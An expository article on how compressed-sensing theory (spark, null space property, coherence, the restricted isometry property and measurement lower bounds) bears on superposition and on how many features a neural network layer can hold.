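# Compressed sensing and neural representations: recovery guarantees, phase transitions and the number of features a layer can hold

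## What does recovering a sparse signal have to do with a network's activations?

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long vector from a much shorter list of linear measurements when most of the vector's entries are zero. Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others built the theory around 2006 for signal processing. A magnetic resonance scanner, for instance, takes measurements slowly, so producing the same image from fewer measurements shortens a patient's time in the machine. In *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Wakin (2008) describe a megapixel picture made up of 25,000 wavelet coefficients (the weights of small wave-like patterns that add up to the picture). They recovered it perfectly from 96,000 measurements, about a tenth of the number of pixels.

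Researchers who study the insides of trained neural networks suspect that a layer holds more properties of its input than it has activations. If so, reading those properties back out is a compressed-sensing problem, and theorems about how few measurements suffice can be used to estimate how many properties a layer can hold. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features extracted from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the idea as arguably no more than taking compressed sensing and a neighbouring field, frame theory, seriously for neural representations. That somewhat overstates the match, because a network differs from a scanner in where the measurement matrix comes from and in what recovers the signal.

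### Activations as sums of feature directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant vector (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of the resulting vector is the activation of one neuron. A layer with m neurons therefore turns every input into an activation vector h, a point in m-dimensional space.

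A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", whose strength is a number x_i. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own fixed direction w_i in activation space, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by the strength of its feature:

h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n = Wx.

Here W is the matrix whose columns are the n feature directions. The features can be complicated functions of the text or image. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

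Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report some evidence for this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture with both. The activation vectors for the first two pictures added up to something close to the vector for the third. Across ten such examples, the match in activation space was well above a baseline, while adding the raw pixels gave no such match. But the test covered only ten pairs of objects, far short of a million features, and other researchers have found features that take up more complicated shapes than a single direction. There is also no settled definition of a feature, though the mathematics requires only the vector x. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but said they were not attached to that definition.

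Superposition is the case in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so n is larger than m. At most m directions in an m-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, so some feature directions must then overlap. The overlap has a cost. The obvious way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with w_i, and if all directions have length one this gives

⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + (the sum over all other features j of x_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩).

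The second term is interference, the error that other active features introduce because their directions overlap with w_i. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so each inner product can be small. Having few features active at once also limits interference, because the sum then has few terms.

Neurons can respond to several unrelated features without superposition, although people often infer superposition from such responses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features stored along perpendicular axes and rotates both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere. Interference depends on the angles between the columns of W.

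### More unknowns than equations

Suppose a layer has m = 4,096 neurons and n = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active on a given input. That number of neurons is ordinary for a language model, but n and k are round guesses, since nobody knows how many features a real layer holds.

Suppose we know W and want to recover x from h. We then have 4,096 equations in a million unknowns. If Wv = 0, then x and x + v produce the same activations, and the vectors v that satisfy this condition form a space of at least 995,904 dimensions. In general, infinitely many values of x therefore fit h equally well.

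Sparsity can remove the ambiguity. A vector is k-sparse if it has at most k non-zero entries, and the positions of those entries are its support. Suppose two different k-sparse vectors x and x' gave the same h. Then W(x − x') = 0, and x − x' has at most 2k non-zero entries. So if W sends no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, h determines x. For the layer above, this requires any 200 columns of W to be linearly independent in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which seems a mild condition. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) includes a slightly stronger condition in its statement of the linear representation hypothesis, requiring that W shrink no 2k-sparse vector below a fixed fraction γ of its length. The activation vectors of two k-sparse vectors are then at least γ times as far apart as the vectors themselves, so a small error in h cannot hide a large difference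 in x.

### Three directions in a plane

The smallest interesting case fits on paper. Put three unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Any two of the directions have an inner product of −1/2. We assume the feature strengths are zero or positive and read the layer with ReLU(W^T h), which takes the inner product of h with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

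If only the first feature is active, with strength t, then W^T h = (t, −t/2, −t/2). ReLU sets the two negative entries to zero and returns (t, 0, 0), which matches the input exactly. The same holds for the other two features by symmetry, so two dimensions can represent three features without error as long as only one is active at a time.

Now let all three be active with equal strength. The three directions cancel, h = 0, and the activations are the same as if nothing were active. No decoder can tell the two cases apart, however clever it is, because the information is gone from h. (A decoder is any procedure that estimates the features x from the activation vector h.)

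*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to represent red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane, because W sends (1, 1, 1) to zero and so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. Allowing at most two of the three primaries rules out salmon and white, but it also means that the smallest strength in every allowed colour is zero. Adding the same amount to all three strengths then cannot turn one allowed colour into another, so the point in the plane determines the colour.

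Recovery here depends partly on the strengths being non-negative. If they could be negative, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) would give the same h, and recovery would be guaranteed only for inputs with a single active feature.

### Which part of a network plays which role

| In compressed sensing | In a network layer | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown sparse signal x | The strengths of the features | 1,000,000 entries, 100 non-zero |
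| One measurement | The activation of one neuron | 4,096 of them |
| The measurement matrix W | The matrix of feature directions | 4,096 by 1,000,000 |
| The recovery algorithm | Whatever reads the layer: the next layer, or a researcher's tool | |

The analogy is weaker in the last row. The standard recovery algorithm, basis pursuit, searches among all vectors x with Wx = h for the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values. Standard optimisation software does this well, but a network layer doesn't perform such a search. It multiplies by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function.

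Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to study this situation with known features. The small network compresses a synthetic vector x into h = Wx and reconstructs it as x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b), where b is the bias. Each entry of x is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the trained model represents only the two most important features when all five are always active, but represents all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each is absent 90% of the time.

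The same paper lists ways in which the toy model departs from compressed sensing. One is the decoder just mentioned, which is a single layer instead of an optimisation. Another is that sparsity in compressed sensing is defined by the number of non-zero entries, whereas in the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so the number of active features varies from input to input. This makes little difference with a million independent features. If p = 0.0001, 100 features are active on average, and the count nearly always falls between 70 and 130.

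The other two differences are more fundamental. Compressed sensing guarantees apply only when the matrix meets certain conditions, and engineers can choose one that does. The toy model learns its matrix, and often leaves out many features so that the others are easier to recover. Its features also differ in importance, so training reduces accuracy on minor features if that improves accuracy on major ones. A theorem about recovering every entry of x equally well therefore doesn't describe what the toy model is trained to do.

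Elhage and colleagues conclude that the toy model solves a similar problem with weaker methods. If no decoder can recover x from so few dimensions, then the toy model's decoder cannot either, so the limits from compressed sensing also apply to superposition. They add that the connection is not entirely straightforward. This caution is fair, because a model that drops some features and approximates others need not obey a limit on exact recovery. The theory's guarantees of recovery are even harder to apply to the toy model, since they assume a stronger decoder.

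In a real network, the researcher doesn't know W either, and must find the directions and the sparse strengths together. This problem is called sparse coding, or dictionary learning. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sparse combinations of learned directions. Its encoder, which is a decoder in the sense used here, estimates the feature strengths from h in one pass, typically with a linear map followed by ReLU. Its second half multiplies those strengths by the learned directions and adds the results to approximate h. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes this as effectively reversing superposition, which is true to the extent that the learned directions match the network's own.

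### Determined, findable, readable

Much of the confusion about what compressed sensing implies for networks comes from conflating three questions: whether h determines x, whether some algorithm can find x, and whether a network layer can find x.

Whether h determines x depends only on W and on which inputs can occur. Knowing that h determines x doesn't provide a way to compute x. *On the error of estimating the sparsest solution of underdetermined linear systems* (2011) notes that even when the sparsest solution is unique, finding it can require a combinatorial search and is in general NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For the layer with a million features, trying every set of 100 would take about 10^442 attempts. Basis pursuit avoids the search, but it requires stronger conditions on W than uniqueness does.

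With the three vectors in the plane, a layer can fail to recover features that an algorithm can recover. Let the first feature have strength 1, the second 0.4 and the third 0. If at most two features are active, h determines x. But W^T h = (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), so ReLU returns (0.8, 0, 0) and loses the second feature. Subtracting the smallest entry of W^T h from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives the correct answer, (1, 0.4, 0). ReLU can't do this because it acts on each entry separately, and finding the smallest requires comparing them.

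Researchers' own measurements can go wrong in a similar way. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how much standard linear similarity measures understate the agreement between two representations in superposition when applied to raw activations. The features can still be recoverable even when the similarity score is low.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish two claims that earlier work often treated as one. Features are linearly represented if the activations are h = Wx. They are linearly readable (the paper's term is "linearly accessible") if each feature i has a probe vector b_i whose inner product with h is within a small error of x_i.

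Shi and colleagues give an example of features that are linearly represented but can't be read accurately by a linear probe. They store two features in a single dimension as h = x_1 − x_2, where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) fails only when both are active, so at p = 0.01 these readings account for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear reading accounts for only half, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear probes could wrongly conclude that the features were barely represented.

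Two feature directions can overlap and still be read without interference. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that are far from perpendicular. They read both perfectly by making the cat probe perpendicular to "happy" and the happy probe perpendicular to "cat". This fails when the number of features, n, exceeds the number of dimensions, m. The inner products between the n probes and n feature directions form a matrix of rank at most m, which cannot be the n-by-n identity, so some interference has to remain. Keeping it small for every k-sparse input requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as the square of k, whereas basis pursuit needs a number that grows roughly in proportion to k.

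## Which properties of the matrix guarantee that sparse inputs can be recovered?

A recovery guarantee in compressed sensing states that if the measurement matrix W has a certain property, some decoder recovers k-sparse x from h = Wx. The weakest useful property ensures only that h determines x. Stronger properties ensure that basis pursuit finds x, and that it comes close when the activations are noisy or x is only roughly sparse. Nearly all of these guarantees are worst-case: they cover every k-sparse input, including difficult combinations of features that may never occur in a network.

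### Uniqueness and the spark

Mathematicians usually state the condition for uniqueness, that W must send no non-zero 2k-sparse vector to zero, in terms of the spark of W. The spark is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. As Lu (2026) shows in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, every h has at most one k-sparse solution if and only if

spark(W) > 2k.

The condition is sufficient because two different k-sparse vectors with the same activations h would differ by a nonzero 2k-sparse vector that W sends to zero, which the condition rules out. It is also necessary. If 2k or fewer columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of the terms to the other side gives two different k-sparse vectors with the same activations.

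Any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most m + 1. The three directions at 120 degrees in a plane reach this maximum with a spark of 3, so h determines every 1-sparse x but not every 2-sparse x. The earlier recovery of two active colours relied on the strengths being non-negative. Lu notes that a matrix with independent Gaussian entries also has spark m + 1, with probability one. With m = 4,096, h would then determine every x with up to 2,048 active features, far more than the 100 in the running example.

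That figure is too optimistic to be useful, because columns count as independent even when some combination of them almost cancels. A tiny error in h can then completely change the recovered input.

### Basis pursuit and the null space property

Basis pursuit avoids searching through possible supports. It finds a vector z that satisfies Wz = h and has the smallest l1 norm ‖z‖_1, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, turn this into a linear program by writing z as the difference of two non-negative vectors and minimising the sum of all their entries. Standard algorithms solve linear programs efficiently.

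The geometry of the l1 norm explains why minimising it favours sparse vectors. In three dimensions, the vectors whose l1 norm is at most r form an octahedron with its corners on the coordinate axes, where two of the three entries are zero. If the octahedron expands from the origin until it touches the flat set of solutions to Wz = h, it tends to touch at a corner or an edge, where some entries are zero. A sphere has no corners, so minimising the ordinary length of z generally gives a vector with no zeros.

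The three directions in the plane show both effects. Let x = (1, 0, 0). Since W sends (1, 1, 1) to zero, the solutions are (1 + c, c, c) for any number c. The l1 norm |1 + c| + 2|c| is smallest at c = 0, which gives back x. Minimising the sum of squares gives c = −1/3 and the vector (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which isn't sparse.

Basis pursuit can fail when two features are active. Let x = (1, 0.4, 0), whose l1 norm is 1.4. The vector (0.6, 0, −0.4) produces the same activations and has an l1 norm of 1, so basis pursuit returns it instead of x. If we require the strengths to be non-negative, c cannot be negative and basis pursuit returns the correct x.

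The general condition for success concerns the null space of W, the set of vectors v with Wv = 0. For a set S of positions, let v_S be the vector v with all entries outside S set to zero, and let v_rest = v − v_S. W has the null space property of order k if every non-zero v in the null space and every set S of k positions satisfy

‖v_S‖_1 < ‖v_rest‖_1.

In words, no k entries of a null-space vector hold half or more of its total absolute value.

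Suppose W has this property and x is k-sparse with support S. Any other solution has the form x + v, where v is a nonzero vector in the null space of W. Adding v reduces the l1 norm on S by at most ‖v_S‖_1 and increases it outside S, where x is zero, by ‖v_rest‖_1. By the property, the increase is larger than the reduction, so x has the smallest l1 norm of any solution and basis pursuit returns it.

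Suppose instead that the property fails for some v and S. Let x = v_S, which is k-sparse. Because Wv = 0, the vector −v_rest gives the same activations as x, and its l1 norm is no larger, so x is not the unique solution of basis pursuit. The null space property is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse vector.

For the three directions, the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). One entry makes up a third of the total and two entries make up two thirds, so the property holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2, which agrees with the calculations above.

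The property depends on W only through its null space. Lu points out that multiplying W by any invertible m-by-m matrix therefore preserves the property, and that adding rows can't destroy it. For a network layer, rotating the activation space or rescaling individual neurons doesn't change which inputs basis pursuit can recover from exact activations, and extra neurons can add to those inputs but can't remove any.

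### Coherence and the square-root limit

Checking the null space property directly would mean examining every vector in a space of at least 995,904 dimensions. Mutual coherence is much simpler. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns of W, once every column has length one, and we write it as μ. In a network, μ is the most interference that one active feature of strength 1 can cause in the direct reading of another. Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse x if

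k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

To prove this, take any v in the null space, so that v_1 w_1 + … + v_n w_n = 0. The inner product of this equation with w_i gives

v_i = −(the sum over all other j of v_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩).

Each inner product is at most μ in absolute value, so |v_i| ≤ μ(‖v‖_1 − |v_i|), which rearranges to |v_i| ≤ ‖v‖_1 · μ/(1 + μ). The absolute values of any k entries therefore sum to at most kμ/(1 + μ) times ‖v‖_1. This factor is below one half exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, and the null space property then holds.

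How small can μ be? When n exceeds m, the Welch bound gives the minimum overlap:

μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

Bandeira and colleagues prove the lower bound on the largest overlap between columns by averaging. The m eigenvalues of WW^T add up to n, since each of the n columns has length one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their squares add up to at least n²/m. This sum of squares also equals the sum of all squared inner products ⟨w_i, w_j⟩², including the n cases where i = j, each of which contributes 1. Subtracting those cases and dividing by the remaining n(n − 1) pairs gives an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest squared overlap must be at least the average.

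Equality requires an equiangular tight frame, a set of unit vectors in which every pair has the same absolute inner product and WW^T is a multiple of the identity matrix. The three directions at 120 degrees form such a frame, with μ = 1/2. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe W^T W in this case as a low-rank approximation to the identity matrix, entry by entry. When the layer is read with W^T h, every other active feature interferes with the same weight, up to sign.

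When n is much larger than m, the Welch bound is close to 1/√m, so coherence can guarantee recovery of at most about √m/2 active features. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0156 and 1/μ is at most about 64.1, so the guarantee holds for k up to 32 at most. Guaranteeing recovery at k = 100 would take about 38,000 dimensions, even if the directions were arranged perfectly. Random directions give a much weaker guarantee. Among a million random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the closest pair has an inner product of about 0.11, which guarantees recovery of only four or five active features.

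This limit comes from the method of proof. Coherence measures the overlap between the worst pair of columns, and the proof assumes that every pair overlaps that much and that all the errors add up with the same sign. For k columns with overlaps of about 1/√m, the total error could be as large as k/√m. If the signs are mixed, as they are for random directions, most of the errors cancel and the total is closer to √(k/m).

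### The restricted isometry property

A condition that takes account of this cancellation has to look at many columns together. The restricted isometry property (RIP), which Candès and Tao introduced, does so by requiring W to roughly preserve the length of sparse vectors. For each sparsity level s, let θ_s be the smallest number for which

(1 − θ_s)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + θ_s)‖x‖²

holds for every s-sparse x, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length. The difference between two k-sparse vectors is 2k-sparse, so a small θ_2k means that different k-sparse inputs produce activation vectors about as far apart as the inputs themselves. If θ_2k is below 1, no non-zero 2k-sparse vector goes to zero and the spark exceeds 2k.

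Bandeira and colleagues give a short proof that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse vector if θ_2k < 1/3. Like the proof for coherence, it shows that the matrix has the null space property.

1. Take a non-zero v in the null space. Sort its entries by absolute value and divide them into blocks of k, so that v_0 contains the k largest entries, v_1 the next k, and so on.
2. For two vectors a and b of length one with k non-zero entries each, in different positions, a + b and a − b both have squared length 2. RIP keeps the squared lengths of W(a + b) and W(a − b) between 2(1 − θ_2k) and 2(1 + θ_2k). The inner product of Wa and Wb is a quarter of the difference between those squared lengths, so it is at most θ_2k in absolute value. W therefore keeps separate blocks nearly perpendicular.
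3. Since Wv = 0, Wv_0 is minus the sum of the other Wv_j. Taking the inner product with Wv_0 and applying step 2 gives (1 − θ_2k)‖v_0‖ ≤ θ_2k(‖v_1‖ + ‖v_2‖ + …).
4. No entry of v_j is larger than the average entry of the block before it, so ‖v_j‖ ≤ ‖v_(j−1)‖_1/√k. Adding these up, the sum in step 3 is at most ‖v‖_1/√k.
5. The l1 norm of v_0 is at most √k‖v_0‖. Combining this with steps 3 and 4 gives ‖v_0‖_1 ≤ ‖v‖_1 · θ_2k/(1 − θ_2k), which is less than half of ‖v‖_1 when θ_2k < 1/3.

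The proof improves on coherence arguments in step 4, where sorting lets it bound the whole tail of v at once instead of adding up the overlap of each pair of columns.

Whether RIP gets past the square-root limit depends on how one bounds θ_s. Gershgorin's eigenvalue theorem gives θ_s ≤ (s − 1)μ, which again limits k to order √m. In the running example, this bound on θ_200 is at least 3.1, which is useless because a bound of 1 or more doesn't rule out the matrix mapping some nonzero sparse vector to zero. The true distortion is far smaller because inner products with mixed signs partly cancel. For 200 random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, random matrix theory predicts that squared lengths change by at most about 49%.

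But RIP requires such a bound for every group of 200 columns. A million columns contain about 10^825 such groups, and the worst are considerably worse than a typical one. The number of dimensions needed to cover all the groups grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. A Gaussian matrix therefore satisfies RIP with high probability once m exceeds a constant times k log(n/k), which allows k to grow almost in proportion to m. That constant determines whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for k = 100.

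The threshold of 1/3 isn't the best possible. Researchers raised it in small steps, through √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, 0.472 and 0.497. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, then proved that

θ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707

is enough. In place of the blocks, their proof writes the small entries of v as a weighted average of sparse vectors, to which RIP applies directly. Davies and Gribonval had already constructed examples, described in *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009), in which basis pursuit can fail once θ_2k reaches 1/√2.

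Cai and Zhang also give counterexamples. One is a matrix whose null space consists of the multiples of a single vector, with k entries equal to 1 and slightly fewer than 2.41k entries equal to about −0.41. The k large entries make up just over half of the total absolute value, so the null space property fails. Yet for large k, θ_2k is barely above 1/√2, so no larger threshold on θ_2k could guarantee recovery for all matrices.

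Basis pursuit can still succeed when θ_2k exceeds 0.707. The three directions in the plane have θ_2 = 1/2, which is above the threshold of 1/3 but below the sharp threshold of 0.707, and basis pursuit recovers every 1-sparse input from them. If we amplify the first neuron tenfold, the coherence of the three directions rises from 0.5 to about 0.985, and θ_2 rises to at least 0.99 however we rescale the matrix as a whole. The null space is still the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so basis pursuit recovers exactly the same inputs as before. θ_2 alone would therefore give no guarantee for this layer, even though basis pursuit still recovers every 1-sparse input.

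### Noise and nearly sparse inputs

Real activations are unlikely to be exact sums of a few feature directions. Suppose h = Wx + e, where the error e has length at most ε, and x has k large entries and the rest are small. A slightly modified basis pursuit then picks the z with the smallest l1 norm among those for which Wz is within ε of h.

Cai and Zhang show that the condition θ_2k < 1/√2 also keeps the error of this version under control. With θ_2k = 1/3, their bound works out as

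‖z − x‖ ≤ 6.2ε + 4.6 · (the sum of the absolute values in the tail)/√k.

If there is no noise and no tail, the error is zero. The constants in the error bound get much larger near the threshold. At θ_2k = 0.7, the factor multiplying ε is about 370, so a matrix that barely meets the condition guarantees exact recovery but gives only a loose bound on the error when there is noise.

The term for the tail can be large too. If 100 features are active with strength 1 and another 1,000 have strength 0.01, the tail adds up to 10. Dividing by √100 leaves 1, so the bound allows an error of 4.6 in a vector of length about 10, even though the tail's length is only about 0.3. A bound in terms of that length would be much tighter, but Lu explains that no decoder can achieve one for every vector without a prohibitive number of measurements. Typical errors may be much smaller than the worst-case bound.

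There is one part of RIP that no noise-tolerant decoder can do without. Keriven and Gribonval (2018), in *Instance Optimal Decoding and the Restricted Isometry Property*, consider only the lower half of the condition, which requires that

‖x − x'‖ ≤ α‖Wx − Wx'‖

for all k-sparse x and x' and some fixed number α. Suppose a decoder recovers k-sparse vectors exactly when there is no noise, and makes an error of at most B times the length of the noise otherwise. Feed it Wx', which is also Wx plus the "noise" Wx' − Wx. The decoder must return x', so the distance between x and x' is at most B‖Wx − Wx'‖, and the condition holds with α = B.

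They also prove the converse, that if the lower half of RIP holds, a noise-tolerant decoder exists. This decoder searches through all k-sparse vectors for the best match to h. The search may be too slow to be practical, so the result shows that h contains the needed information but leaves open how to extract it. The lower half of RIP is essentially the condition that Peng and colleagues included in their version of the linear representation hypothesis, with γ = 1/α. If a layer violates it badly, no decoder can reliably read all k-sparse inputs when there is noise. The upper half is less fundamental, and the layer with the amplified neuron mainly violates that half.

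### What it costs to check a matrix

Coherence is easy to compute. A million columns form about 5 × 10^11 pairs, and each pair's inner product takes 4,096 multiplications. A modern graphics processor can do that in about a minute.

No comparable method is known for the other conditions. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*, proved that computing the spark, the best RIP constant or the best constant in the null space property is NP-hard. Their proof builds a matrix from a graph, with one column per edge. The matrix has a linearly dependent set of columns of a particular size only if the graph contains k vertices that are all connected to each other. A fast way to compute the spark would therefore give a fast way to find such groups of vertices, which is a well-known hard problem.

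Even confirming a proposed value of θ_s is hard. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) shows this by choosing a value extremely close to 1. RIP at that value requires little more than that the matrix maps no nonzero s-sparse vector to zero, so checking it would also decide whether the spark exceeds s. These hardness results concern the worst case and don't rule out a useful bound for a particular matrix. Tillmann and Pfetsch mention several methods that compute such bounds by solving an easier, relaxed problem.

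Engineers avoid having to check RIP by drawing the matrix at random, because theorems guarantee that such a matrix satisfies it with high probability. Building a matrix that satisfies RIP by an explicit rule is much harder. Bandeira and colleagues know of only one unconditional construction, by Bourgain and others, that works for k beyond order √m, and it reaches only m^(1/2 + ε) for some small positive ε. Training produces a matrix in neither of these ways, so whether a trained matrix satisfies RIP is an empirical question.

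For a single input, checking is cheap. Bandeira and colleagues describe a test that applies to one particular x with support S. Let W_S be the columns of W in S, and assume they are independent. Let σ be the list of signs (+1 or −1) of the non-zero entries of x. Compute

u = W_S (W_S^T W_S)^(−1) σ.

The inner product of u with each column in S equals the sign of the corresponding entry of x. If its inner product with every other column is strictly between −1 and 1, basis pursuit recovers x. This is because any z with Wz = h satisfies ‖z‖_1 ≥ ⟨W^T u, z⟩ = ⟨u, h⟩, and for x itself the two sides are equal. So no other solution has a smaller l1 norm, and the strict inequality and the independence of the columns in S together rule out a tie.

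With 100 active features, the test requires solving 100 equations and then taking a million inner products. If the directions are random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest inner product outside the support is typically about 0.8, so basis pursuit recovers a typical input with 100 active features. This is about twenty times as many as the coherence bound guarantees for the same matrix.

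## How many dimensions does a k-sparse input need?

A layer that stores n features with at most k active at once needs k log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, for any decoder to recover every input stably. The factor k is there because k unknown strengths take at least k numbers to store, and the logarithm is there because we don't know in advance which features are active.

### Counting the supports

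Identifying one of the roughly 10^442 possible sets of 100 active features takes log2 of that number, or about 1,468 bits. In general, identifying which k of n features are active (the support) takes between k log2(n/k) and k log2(en/k) bits, where e ≈ 2.718, so k log(n/k) is roughly the information in the support.

Counting gives the logarithm only if the precision of each neuron stays fixed while n grows. If each neuron's activation has b bits of precision, the lower bound from counting is 1,468/b neurons. With 16 bits that is only 92, fewer than the number of active features. If activations are exact real numbers, counting gives no bound, because a single real number can hold any amount of information.

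### Two measurements per active feature

The logarithm is unnecessary with exact arithmetic. Cohen, Dahmen and DeVore (2009), in *Compressed Sensing and Best k-Term Approximation*, give a matrix with only 2k rows from which every k-sparse x can in principle be recovered. Its column j is (1, t_j, t_j², …, t_j^(2k−1)), where t_1, …, t_n are different positive numbers. Any 2k of these columns are linearly independent, so h determines x. When k = 100, for example, 200 dimensions are enough for any number of features.

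Decoding can also be fast. *Sparse Recovery* (Moitra, 2015) describes Prony's method, which dates from 1795 and recovers x from the first 2k values of its discrete Fourier transform. If position b is active, it contributes x_b z_b^a to measurement number a, where z_b is a complex number that identifies the position. The method finds the polynomial of degree k whose roots are the z_b of the active positions. Multiplying k + 1 consecutive measurements by the polynomial's coefficients and adding the results gives zero, because each active position contributes a multiple of the polynomial's value at z_b, which is zero. The 2k measurements supply k such equations, which determine the coefficients up to scale. The roots then give the support, and a second linear system gives the strengths. *Signal Recovery From Product of Two Vandermonde Matrices* (Kapetanović, 2024) presents another class of matrices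 with 2k rows and a decoder that runs in time polynomial in k.

So fast decoding doesn't require the logarithm in general, but these schemes are unstable, as the running example shows. Suppose 200 neighbouring positions have the binomial coefficients of order 199 as strengths, scaled so that the largest is 1, and alternate positions are split between two vectors. The vectors have 100 active features each and none in common, yet their first 200 Fourier values differ by less than 10^−600. No physical device could tell them apart. Using the first 4,096 Fourier values would barely help, since those differ by less than 10^−370, so even a large number of dimensions is no use with a bad matrix.

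### Why k log(n/k) dimensions are enough

Random matrices avoid this problem. Let the entries of W be independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/m. For any one fixed x, the squared length of Wx equals that of x on average, and the probability that it is off by more than a fraction ε is at most

2 exp(−c(ε) m), where c(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6.

Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues (2008), in *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices*, extend this from one vector to all s-sparse vectors, which is what RIP requires. (To recover k-sparse inputs, take s = 2k.)

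They begin with a single support of s positions. The unit vectors on that support form a sphere in s dimensions. There are infinitely many of them, but a set of (12/η)^s points is enough to put every unit vector within η/4 of some point in the set. Suppose W changes the squared length of each of these points by at most a fraction η/2. Let 1 + A be the most by which W stretches any vector on the support. Every unit vector is one of the points plus a remainder of length at most η/4, so

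1 + A ≤ 1 + η/2 + (1 + A)η/4,

which gives A ≤ η. A similar step shows that W shrinks no vector by more than a fraction η. Controlling a finite number of points therefore controls every vector on the support.

Now consider all the supports together. There are at most (en/s)^s of them, each with its own set of points. The probability that W fails on at least one point is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

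2 exp( s ln(en/s) + s ln(12/η) − c(η/2) m ).

This becomes tiny once m is somewhat larger than

s [ ln(en/s) + ln(12/η) ] / c(η/2).

The first logarithm comes from the number of supports and the second from the number of points on each. If we knew the support in advance, only the second would remain, and m would be proportional to s regardless of how many features the layer stored. The failure probability for each point falls exponentially with m, so even an enormous number of supports adds only a logarithmic term to m.

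### Why stable recovery cannot use fewer

Could a cleverer matrix, or a cleverer decoder, do better? Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues (2011), in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery*, prove that it could not, apart from the constant. They assume that the decoder's output x̂ satisfies

‖x − x̂‖_1 ≤ C · (the smallest l1 distance from x to any k-sparse vector)

for every x and some constant C. The decoder must recover k-sparse vectors exactly, and if x also has a tail of weak features, the error must be at most proportional to the size of that tail. Their proof packs many separate regions into the activation space:

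1. Divide the n positions into k blocks of n/k, and consider the vectors with a single 1 in each block. A standard result on error-correcting codes gives a large set Y of such vectors in which any two disagree on at least half of the blocks, so that their l1 distance is at least k. The logarithm of the size of Y is about half of k log(n/k) when n/k is large. In the running example, Y has at least 10^170 members.
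2. Surround each y in Y with the vectors y + z for which the tail z has l1 norm at most γk, where γ = 1/(3 + 2C).
3. Suppose two of these regions overlapped in activation space, so that W(y + z) = W(y' + z') for different y and y'. The decoder would return the same output in both cases. By assumption, that output lies within (1 + C)γk of y, and also within (1 + C)γk of y'. But then y and y' would be less than k apart, which contradicts step 1.
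4. The regions therefore don't overlap in activation space. They are all copies of the same m-dimensional shape, and they all fit inside a version of that shape enlarged by a factor of (1 + γ)/γ = 4 + 2C. Enlarging the shape multiplies its volume by (4 + 2C)^m, so Y has at most (4 + 2C)^m members.

Taking logarithms gives m ≥ log|Y| / log(4 + 2C), which is a constant times k log(n/k). Each extra dimension increases the number of inputs a stable decoder can distinguish by at most a constant factor.

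This bound doesn't apply to the schemes with 2k measurements because they don't meet its assumption. Step 3 applies the decoder to y + z, which isn't exactly sparse, and Prony's method has no useful guarantee for such inputs.

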